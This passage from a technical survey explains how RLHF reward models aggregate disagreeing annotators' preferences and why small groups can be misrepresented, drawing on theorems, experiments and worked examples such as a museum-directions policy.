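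Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would drop to 40% and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling recovers the order of average utilities when individual deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for each answer. A group that cares intensely about one kind of answer breaks this condition. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but deprives low-income students of information they need to judge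 whether they can afford college.

The researchers also tested pooling on real comparisons. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion applied. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested all three on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a model into harmful behaviour. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the combined model was almost as accurate as the helpfulness model at predicting the more helpful answer (68.2% against 72.6%). Pooling therefore reduced performance much more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, even though each criterion supplied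 half of the data.

A developer can measure this kind of disagreement without knowing who or what caused it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that gives each answer a mean score and a variance. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

The Borda theorem assumes a reward that can score every answer independently. Real reward models share parameters across answers, which can break even the guarantees of a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can rank answer A below answer B even when every annotator prefers A.

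### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues turn the pooling gap into a lower bound on how badly a single reward must fit a group. They start from the weighted average above, where group u makes up a share η(u) of the annotators. They also assume that rewards are linear, meaning that each reward is a weighted sum of features that a fixed function computes from a prompt and an answer. The feature vector has length at most D, and the weights are φ_u for group u and φ_pool for the pooled reward.

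Another assumption concerns how far the group stands apart. The diversity of two groups is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of answers, this is the difference between their chances of choosing A. For some other group j, the following quantity must be positive:

ε = diversity(u, j) − the largest diversity(k, j) over all groups k other than u

In other words, group u must differ from group j more than any other group does. Under these assumptions, the reward mismatch satisfies:

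‖φ_pool − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

The pooled choices are a weighted average that includes group u with weight η(u), so their distance from group j's choices is at most η(u) times the diversity of u and j, plus 1 − η(u) times the largest diversity between j and any remaining group. Subtracting this bound from the diversity of u and j leaves a distance of at least ε(1 − η(u)) between group u's choices and the pooled choices. Because choice probabilities change only gradually as the weights change, a given distance in choices requires a minimum distance in weights.

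In the 80/20 example, ε is the difference between 62.2% and 4.7%, or 0.575. If A has the feature value ½ and B has −½, then D is ½ and the weight equals the reward difference. The bound guarantees a mismatch of at least 0.23 for the minority and 0.06 for the majority. The actual mismatches are 3.03 and 0.47, so the bound holds but is very loose.

With two groups, ε is positive whenever they differ. With three or more, requiring a positive ε excludes some obvious cases. If two small groups have the same preferences and oppose the majority, neither stands apart more than the other, so ε is not positive for either. The theorem's guarantee then covers neither group, although the pooled reward misrepresents both. Merging them into one group restores the guarantee.

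Chakraborty and colleagues carry the mismatch over to the policy. Their alignment gap compares two policies by the KL-penalised objective, using group u's own reward. One is the best policy for that group, and the other is the policy tuned on the pooled reward. They state that:

alignment gap ≥ λ · ε(1 − η(u)) / (64 · β² · L · D²)

Here β is the KL coefficient, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L is another constant from the proof. The bound grows as a group becomes more distinctive, its share shrinks, or the KL penalty weakens.

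The printed bound calls for caution for two reasons. The proof sketch squares the reward mismatch, which would give the square of ε(1 − η(u)) and hence a smaller bound. The factor 1/β² also cannot hold as β shrinks toward zero unless the constant L grows. By the exact solution for the tuned policy, the gap on a prompt equals β times the KL divergence of the single-reward policy from the group's own best policy, and this gap stays finite when rewards are bounded. For the minority in the 80/20 example, with a balanced reference policy, the gap is 0.88 at β = 1, 1.65 at β = 0.1 and 2.85 at β = 0.01, and it levels off at 3.

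The paper calls this an impossibility result for single-reward training, although any single policy falls short of at least one group's ideal when groups want different answers to the same prompt, whatever its training signal. The pooled reward differs in that the shortfall depends on the mix of annotators and nobody chose the resulting compromise.

### Two tests of single-reward training

Chakraborty and colleagues tested single-reward training on IMDb film reviews. They built two artificial groups of annotators. The majority, with 80% of the preference data, preferred reviews that a classifier scored as more positive, while the minority, with 20%, preferred shorter reviews. The team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a single reward learned from both groups' comparisons. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

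The two groups' preferences are compatible, since a review can be both positive and short. The paper's method, which repeatedly trains on the reward of the group that is currently worst off, produced reviews that were both. Pooling alone should not have erased the minority's preference for short reviews. If the majority is indifferent to length, the shorter of two equally positive reviews should win about 60% of comparisons (half of the majority's choices plus all of the minority's), so the pooled reward should weakly favour brevity. The loss of that preference suggests that something besides the weighted average played a part. Longer reviews may tend to score as more positive, or the optimisation itself may be responsible.

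In a second test, the team studied the reward model alone. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, trained single reward models on mixtures of the groups' comparisons, and measured how often each model predicted each group's choices in held-out data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
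| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage has already occurred at a majority-to-minority ratio of 2 to 1, when the minority still supplies a third of the data. A smaller share also means less information about the group, so the test measures the pooling gap and estimation error together. But a reward that only lacked data about the minority should do no worse than chance, which is 50%. Accuracy of 42% indicates that the reward had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to people who wanted the opposite.

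The team also tuned Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these rewards, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the untuned model's on 50 prompts. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the tuned model won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's.

### How much average utility can be lost

The 80/20 example shows that a pooled reward can favour the answer with the lower average utility, but not how large the loss can become. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of choosing x over y is σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The choice sharpness κ sets how reliably choices follow utilities (the paper writes β for it). A method's distortion is the largest possible value of this ratio, over all populations and reference policies:

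(highest average utility of any policy within the KL limit) / (average utility of the method's policy)

A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means people may get only a third of the average utility possible.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (κ/2)(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)), which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while the majority values the special answer at 0 and the others at some tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the special answer can't be identified from the data.

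The 80/20 example comes close to this limit, which is 1.66 at κ = 3. With that κ, the example corresponds to a minority that values B at 1 and A at 0, and a majority that values A at 1/6 and B at 0. The average utility is 0.20 for B and 0.13 for A, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.5.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which does not reduce the comparisons to a reward. Nash learning searches for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy within the KL limit.

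| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about κ and the order of κ² | Can grow exponentially in κ, or without bound if the pairs are chosen unfavourably |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |

The proof for Nash learning uses the fact that its policy wins at least half of the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For any two policies, the first one's win rate against the second minus one half is at most κ(U₁/4 − ℓU₂), where U₁ and U₂ are their average utilities and ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ. When the first is the Nash policy and the second is the one with the highest average utility, this bound must be at least zero, so the highest average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the Nash policy. This factor equals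 the unavoidable loss above.

RLHF does much worse in a case where annotators mostly compared answers that the policy rarely gives. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everybody values c at 1, a at 1/κ and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Almost every comparison involving a or b is against c, and both nearly always lose. The minority's votes give b slightly more wins than a, so b gets the higher pooled reward. This would not matter if the policy could give c, but the reference policy hardly ever does, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy close to the reference. That leaves a and b, and RLHF picks b, the answer almost everyone values least. At κ = 10, a minority of two people in 10,000 is enough to cause this, even though the average utility of a is then 500 times that of b.

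This construction depends on a mismatch between the answers that annotators compared and the answers that the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), which Haghtalab also co-wrote, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can be. In what they call a representative regime, the method's distortion grows as κB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions of answers. When the distributions match, the distortion is of order κ, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In their summary for general readers, they conclude that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

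The two results are compatible. The exponential loss comes from training on comparisons between poorly chosen answers, and a developer can largely avoid it by sampling the answers from the reference policy. A loss of about κ/2 is still unavoidable, and the reply also concerns the average.

### Why a good average protects no one in particular

Even with a guarantee about average utility, any group can get nothing if the others gain enough. Suppose 90% of people value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 10% value B at 1 and A at 0. The average utility is 0.18 for A and 0.10 for B, so a policy that always gives A maximises average utility, and the 10% get nothing.

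Nash learning can do the same. In the 80/20 example, A wins 50.7% of comparisons, so without a KL limit the Nash policy gives A every time. The minority then gets zero utility, even though Nash learning has the best distortion guarantee available. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which seeks guarantees for several groups at once, also notes that Nash learning's guarantee for the population does not extend to subgroups. Gölz and colleagues call satisfying users on average a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment.

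### Resolving disagreement before training

Many developers remove disagreement from the data before training a reward model or policy. When several people judge the same pair, the developer may record only the majority's choice. In the 80/20 example, majority labels from a large enough panel would turn A's 50.7% win rate into 100%. Halpern and colleagues show that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to such labels replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote.

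Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how such choices affect the trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five model answers to prompts about gender. Participants used five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs. An average of 3.1 people rated each pair, and they gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases.

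The team combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to tune seven models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers, and its scores agreed with expert judgements 85% of the time.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
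| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Some of the differences between methods may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating leaves 5,475 training labels, while requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the pairs, or roughly 260. Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare because both reduce each pair to one label. Averaging did much better, which suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information that a vote discards. Recording strength of feeling also helped. With every rating kept, the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 and a two-point version by 0.198, though the two-point version also left out neutral ratings.

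Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. That difference is less than half the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and using majority voting.

Ali and colleagues did not ask any group to judge the tuned models, so lower toxicity does not show that a model serves minority raters better. Raters within the same group also disagreed, which makes it harder to treat a group as having a single set of preferences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups. A reward learned from women alone would still combine the preferences of women who disagree.

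## Why a learned reward is less accurate for small groups

Every learned reward has some estimation error in addition to any pooling gap, because no developer has unlimited comparisons. This error is usually larger for a group that supplied little data. This is clearest when a developer fits a reward to one group's comparisons alone, because the pooling gap is then zero.

### How the error shrinks with more comparisons

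Suppose N members of a group each compare the same two answers, and each picks the group's favourite with probability p. The standard error of the fitted reward difference is about 1/√(N · p(1 − p)), so quadrupling the data halves the error. When the group is close to indifferent, the error is 0.14 for 200 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000. The error is larger when preferences are strong. If the true difference is 3, so that 95% of choices go the same way, the error for 200 comparisons is 0.33.

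A reward model has to score many different answers at once. For that case, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, restate a bound that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k features. Group u's true weights are φ_u, and φ̂_u is the estimate from the group's own N_u comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ:

‖φ̂_u − φ_u‖ ≤ C · √( (k + log(1/δ)) / (γ² · N_u) + λB² )

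C is a constant, B limits the size of the weights, and λ is a small number that stabilises the calculation. γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the strongest preference the model allows, so strong preferences loosen the bound here too. The first term under the root comes from sampling, and its contribution shrinks as 1/√N_u. If a group supplied 200 of 10,000 comparisons, this contribution is about 7 times (√(10,000/200)) as large as if the group had supplied all 10,000.

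The left-hand side weights the error in each direction by how much the group's compared answers differed in that direction, plus λ. If a group's members only ever compared answers of equal length, their choices contain no information about whether they like long answers, and under the bound, the error on length can be about as large as B allows. Another thousand such comparisons would not help. If 20 of the 200 comparisons involved different lengths, the group would effectively have 20 comparisons from which to learn its preference about length.

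The same reasoning applies to a pooled reward, except that comparisons from every group count. In the homework example, the parents' 5% share adds little estimation error on exercises that pupils and teachers also ask about, but more on requests that only parents make, such as how to talk to the school about a child's reading difficulty. Shared-representation training, which learns common features from all groups' data, also relies on this overlap between groups' requests.

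Mukherjee and colleagues also show the effect of scarce data by repeating the film-review experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF*, in which the majority likes positive reviews and the minority likes short ones. They used a separate reward for each group and varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. At small shares, the minority's score was well below that of a policy trained on the true rewards, and it came near parity with the majority's only at a share of about 20%. Because each group had its own reward, averaging the two groups' preferences cannot explain the shortfall.

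### What scarcity costs once the reward is optimised

A sevenfold error in the learned reward does not necessarily cause a sevenfold loss for the group, because a developer only has to find good answers, which takes less information than measuring every reward precisely. Under the scaling law from Aouad and colleagues, when the KL budget is large, the average gain from M comparisons is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the spread of gold rewards and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt.

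The law describes a single gold reward and was not originally tested on groups, but we can apply it to a group's own data as an illustration. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, 5% of which came from one group.

| Chance that an answer is relevant (p) | Ceiling with 100,000 comparisons | Ceiling with 5,000 comparisons | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9σ | 4.3σ | 13% |
| 0.001 | 3.3σ | 2.2σ | 33% |
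| 0.0001 | 2.5σ | 1.2σ | 52% |

If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the group's 5,000 comparisons contain up to 10,000 relevant answers, and the best of these is nearly as good as the best of the full dataset's 200,000. If an answer is relevant to a new prompt with probability p = 0.001, the group has only about 10 relevant answers, compared with about 200 in the full dataset. If p = 0.0001, the group has about one.

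Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts. On this reading, having little data matters most where answers generalise poorly. A group that mainly wants a friendlier tone loses little by being small, since a few thousand comparisons are enough for the reward model to learn that tone across prompts. A group whose questions depend on local law or a rare illness loses much more. The table gives each group's ceiling, assuming the best possible use of the data, and a reward model with large errors can leave a group far below it.

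### Average scores

Researchers have compared how reward models treat different groups by average score, by accuracy at predicting choices, and by agreement with a group's opinions. People may call a gap in any of these "bias", but a gap in one does not imply a gap in another.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the average scores that eight reward models gave to paper abstracts from eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each model scored 2,000 abstracts per field, treating each abstract as the answer to a request to write one for that paper's title. The researchers argued that a fair model should give every field the same average, since experts had written all the abstracts. For every model, however, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

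This result is weak evidence that any group gets worse answers. The titles differ between fields, and a Bradley–Terry reward has no common zero across prompts, so a model could score economics lower throughout and still rank economics abstracts perfectly. To make models comparable, Song and colleagues divided the largest gap between fields by the model's overall average, but that average depends on the same arbitrary zero. Apart from one negative figure, the results range from about 10% to 263%. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model had the second-smallest gap by this measure but the second-strongest evidence of a difference in the significance test. The groups were also fields of study, not annotators or users with known preferences.

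*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by holding the answer fixed. The team built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. A language model judged whether this difference should affect the answer, following a policy the team wrote with domain experts, and they kept the pairs where it should not. A small model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored each answer under both versions of its prompt. The analysis covers only answers that needed no change of wording between versions, so the reward model scored the same answer text both times.

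| Comparison | Average advantage | How often the first version scored higher | Advantage for answers written to the first version | Advantage for answers written to the second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White over black | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male over female | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The researchers split the advantage into two parts. Averaging the last two columns gives a constant preference of about 0.24 for the white and male prompts. Half the difference between those columns gives an own-prompt bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, which an answer gets under the prompt it was written for.

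Only the bonus affects training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm the team used. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels and is harmless here, even though it is larger. The bonus rewards the policy for answering the two groups differently. The test does not show where either part comes from. Sparse data could produce them, but so could annotators who consistently preferred tailored answers, and in that case more comparisons from the same people would not remove the effect.

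### Accuracy on a group's choices

Accuracy is closer to what matters in training, because it measures how often the reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt correctly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The paper used rule-based software to translate 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark into the dialect, along with a preferred and a rejected answer to each. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

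The test keeps the recorded preference the same in both versions, so a difference in what the two groups want cannot cause the drop in accuracy. A uniform penalty on the dialect cannot explain it either, because both answers are in the dialect. The remaining explanation is that the reward model makes errors on unfamiliar text, as it would if the training data covered the dialect poorly.

The translations may account for some of the unfamiliarity, though. Speakers of the dialect had rated the software's output on other texts as only moderately natural, at 3.0 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher than the dialect on the machine translations. On 2,365 pairs of texts with human-written versions in both varieties, only 6 did, and the other 11 scored the dialect higher. The accuracy test used only machine translations, so the 4-point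 drop may overstate the loss for people's real writing.

Low accuracy for a minority can also be unrelated to scarcity. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two benchmarks where some user preferences are much more common than others.

| Benchmark and training method | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, standard training | 87.9% | 56.7% |
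| Personal-LLM, reweighted | 90.1% | 73.3% |
| DSP, standard training | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| DSP, reweighted | 76.4% | 72.7% |

On DSP, standard training left the reward model's accuracy for the minority well below chance, as in the simulated groups of *MaxMin-RLHF*, so the model had presumably applied the majority's preferences to these users. Reweighting supports this explanation because it more than doubled accuracy for the minority on DSP without adding any comparisons. Most of the original shortfall therefore cannot have come from a lack of data.

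On Personal-LLM, a gap of 17 points remained after reweighting. Estimation error may explain part of it, but the minority's choices may also be harder to predict. Some people choose less consistently than others, and more data doesn't help a reward model predict the random part of their choices. To compare accuracy fairly, we would need to know how accurate the best possible reward could be for each group, which none of these tests measures.

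### Agreement with a group's opinions

A reward model can also favour one side of a question that people disagree on. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured this with seven open reward models and 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Each model scored every answer to each question. Elle exponentiated the scores and divided each result by their total to get percentages, then compared these with the percentages of people in each of 60 demographic groups who had chosen each answer. The comparison gives an agreement score, where 1 means the two sets of percentages match exactly.

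Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, which contains conversations between language models and people from many countries, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the groups that matched best were largely the same from model to model. Across the survey groups, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. It reached 0.91 for income groups but was only 0.05 for citizenship. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education.

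A reward model that gives every option nearly the same score produces nearly equal percentages, which resemble the answers of a split group more than those of a group with firm views. Flat scores could therefore make a model appear to agree with moderates in these rankings when it barely distinguishes between the options. Elle did find that groups with more extreme political views tended to rank poorly. The study did not compare the rankings with who had annotated each model's training data, so it cannot establish that under-represented groups fare worse. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and Elle notes that newer models need testing.

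Even within the same set of models, opinion agreement can differ from accuracy. On a different benchmark, whose questions have correct answers, all seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women. Elle tried to improve agreement by describing the target group in the prompt. This had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without the description.

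A learned reward can differ from a group's opinions because of estimation error or the pooling gap, and an agreement score does not separate the two. When the groups are split on a survey question, the difference is mostly about whose opinion the reward should represent.

### Constraints that equalise accuracy

A developer can require a reward model to treat groups similarly while it is learning. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, call their method FARO. For each comparison, the reward implies a probability that the annotator would make the recorded choice. Let q be the average of this probability over a group's comparisons. FARO minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss while keeping the differences in q between groups below a chosen tolerance. It offers three versions of the constraint:

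| Constraint | What has to be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | q over all of a group's comparisons |
| Equalised odds | q over the comparisons that the reward ranks correctly, and q over those it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | q among people who share another attribute, such as age, that may properly affect the answer |

In FARO, "demographic parity" means roughly equal accuracy, with partial credit for confidence, whereas Song and colleagues use the term for equal average scores. Despite its name, FARO's counterfactual fairness does not involve the test Demir and colleagues used, which changes a person's race or gender and scores the answer again.

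During training, FARO adds a penalty for each violated constraint and increases the penalty for as long as the violation lasts. To save computation, it compares each group with only one reference group. Two other groups can therefore differ by up to the sum of their tolerances.

The researchers prove that, with high probability, the violation on new data exceeds the tolerance by at most the sum of three terms. More computation reduces two of them. The third is proportional to √(1/n_min), where n_min is the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from that group. The size of the smallest group therefore limits a fairness constraint just as it limits the learned reward. The algorithm can make accuracy equal on the comparisons it has, but equal accuracy on 200 comparisons is weak evidence that accuracy will be equal on the next 200.

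To test FARO, the team trained rewards on PRISM for three small language models and used a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. On questions that did not give enough information to answer, bias fell in all nine combinations of model and constraint. The largest improvement was for Google's Gemma-2-2b under demographic parity, where the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 and accuracy hardly changed. However, the team compared the results with the original language model, not with an unconstrained reward trained on the same data, so some of the improvement may come from reward training in general. The benchmark also measures stereotypes about groups, not how well the reward predicts those groups' own preferences.

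Equal accuracy would still leave several problems open. Training can meet a constraint on the accuracy gap by making the reward worse for the better-served group. In the extreme case, a reward that gives every answer the same score has q = 0.5 for everyone and satisfies demographic parity, and only the Bradley–Terry loss discourages such a reward.

Equalising accuracy also does not remove the pooling gap. Suppose two groups agree on 80% of comparisons and have opposite preferences on the other 20%, and the reward model can't distinguish between the groups. A model that always matches the majority's preferences is 100% accurate for the majority and 80% accurate for the minority. Matching each group on half of the disputed comparisons makes the model 90% accurate for both. If the majority makes up 95% of the data, overall accuracy falls from 99% to 90%. This may be the right way to divide the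 errors between the groups, but neither group gets a reward that describes its preferences.

Finally, accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do more harm than others under optimisation. A learned reward could be 70% accurate for each of two groups, with its errors for the first spread over near-ties and its errors for the second concentrated on a rare kind of answer that it greatly overrates. Best-of-n selection would do little harm to the first group. For the second, it would favour the overrated answers, as it did with the extremely long answer in the earlier example. An accuracy test on ordinary answers could miss this problem because the overrated answers rarely appear in it.

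### What an audit can detect

It is also hard to audit a model's performance for a small group. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 test comparisons to measure how often people prefer the tuned model's answer to the reference policy's, and 50 of them (5%) come from the group. For a win rate near one half, the 95% margin of error with n comparisons is about 0.98/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for the full sample and 14 for the group.

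| | Comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 950 | ±3 points |
| The 5% group | 50 | ±14 points |
| The 5% group, with enough data for the same precision | About 1,070 | ±3 points |

With 50 comparisons, an observed win rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. The tuned model could be clearly worse or clearly better for the group, and the audit would not show which. The developer would need about 21,400 comparisons in total to get 1,070 from the group through random sampling, so deliberately recruiting members of the group is far cheaper.

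Real test sets can be larger and still have this problem. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating rewards to individual annotators, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 21,474 comparisons from PRISM. The model was right on 64% of another 5,402 comparisons from 278 new people. A group that made up 5% of this test data would have about 270 comparisons, so its accuracy would have a margin of error of ±6 points. But those comparisons would come from only about 14 people, and one person's choices tend to be similar. If the correlation between two of the same person's results were 0.1, the 270 comparisons would give only as much information as about 95 independent ones, and the margin would be closer to ±10 points.

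Testing many groups adds false alarms. With 60 demographic groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, a developer should expect about three significant results even if the reward model treats every group alike. Stricter thresholds prevent this, but they also make real differences in small groups harder to find.

Paired tests need less data. Mire and colleagues could detect drops of a few points because each item appeared in both varieties of English, so differences between items did not affect the comparison. The prompt swaps by Demir and colleagues have the same advantage. These designs work when the developer knows which wording change to test and can assume that the right answer stays the same. To learn whether a reward matches what a group's members want, the developer has to survey enough of them.

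## How policy optimisation can leave a minority group worse off

Suppose a developer has surveyed enough people to know exactly how much each group values every answer, and trains a policy on the average. This proxy reward has no estimation error, but optimising it can still make a minority worse off, often after helping it at first. Each step moves the policy towards answers with high proxy scores, so a group gains only if the answers it values also tend to score well.

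### How fast a group gains or loses

Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimisation. The exact solution for the KL-penalised policy is then:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z_λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to λ gives:

d log π_λ(y) / dλ = r(y) − E_λ[r]

E_λ[r] is the average proxy reward under the current policy. An answer's probability rises while its proxy reward is above this average and falls once the average exceeds it.

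Let g be the reward of one group. Its expected value is the sum of π_λ(y) · g(y) over all answers, so it changes at the rate:

dE_λ[g] / dλ = E_λ[g · (r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(g, r)

The minority group gains while its reward and the proxy have a positive covariance under the current policy, and loses when the covariance is negative. Choi, Nam and Lee's formula for early gains uses the same covariance under the reference policy. As optimisation changes the mix of answers, the covariance changes and can switch sign.

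The proxy's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the measured reward never falls along this path. With many prompts, a group's rate is the covariance within each prompt, averaged over the prompts its members write.

If the proxy is an exact weighted average of the groups' rewards, the weighted average of their rates equals the variance of the proxy. Some group must therefore gain at every step until the policy stops changing, but it need not be the minority. If the minority has weight w and the majority has weight 1 − w, the minority's rate is:

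w · Var_λ(g_min) + (1 − w) · Cov_λ(g_min, g_maj)

The first term is the minority's own influence on the proxy, and it is never negative. The second is negative when the two groups tend to disagree about the answers the policy currently gives. With w = 0.2, the minority loses whenever the covariance between the two groups' rewards is less than −1/4 times the variance of the minority's reward.

### A fall without any estimation error

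Suppose people ask for directions to a museum, and a minority of them, 20%, find stairs difficult. The prompt does not show which group a person belongs to. The reference policy gives wrong directions half of the time, route A a quarter of the time, and route B a quarter of the time. Route A is short but has stairs, while route B is longer but step-free.

| Answer | Reference probability | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Proxy (80/20 average) |
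|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong directions | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route A (stairs) | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Route B (step-free) | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

A reward learned from pooled choices would usually differ from this average, so the example sets that difficulty aside. The formula above gives the policy at each strength of optimisation:

| λ | KL (nats) | Wrong | Route A | Route B | Minority's reward | Majority's reward | Proxy |
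|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 0.40 | 11% | 59% | 30% | 0.89 | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 5% | 70% | 26% | 0.86 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 0.61 | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Infinity | 1.39 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.70 |

The minority's reward rises until about 0.4 nats, then falls. By about 1.1 nats, the minority is worse off than under the reference policy. This is over-optimisation when judged by the minority's own reward, although the proxy contains no error. A developer who checked the average reward would see no problem, because the average equals the proxy and rises throughout.

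The minority gains early on because wrong directions become rarer, which everybody wants. It loses because route A gradually replaces route B. Its covariance with the proxy splits exactly into these two effects:

| λ | Effect of fewer wrong directions | Effect of route A replacing route B | Minority's net rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.45 | −0.09 | +0.36 |
| 1 | +0.24 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| 1.4 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
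| 2 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The conflict over routes harms the minority from the start, but at first the shared gain from fewer wrong directions outweighs this harm. Once wrong directions are rare, the policy can raise the proxy only by replacing route B with route A. If the reference policy had given only the two good routes, the minority would have been worse off from the first step.

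The outcome also depends on the minority's share of the proxy. With a share of 10%, the minority's reward would peak earlier, at λ = 1.1, and reach only 0.81. Above 40%, route B would have the higher average reward, so the minority would gain throughout and the majority's reward would eventually peak and fall. The threshold is below 50% because the minority prefers B by 1.5, while the majority prefers A by only 1.

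### How an error moves the peak

A real proxy also contains estimation error. Suppose the reward model's score is wrong only for route B, perhaps because few people who needed a step-free route compared answers.

| Error in route B's score | λ at the minority's peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Minority's reward at the peak | Minority's reward in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
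| 0 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| +0.3 | 2.0 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
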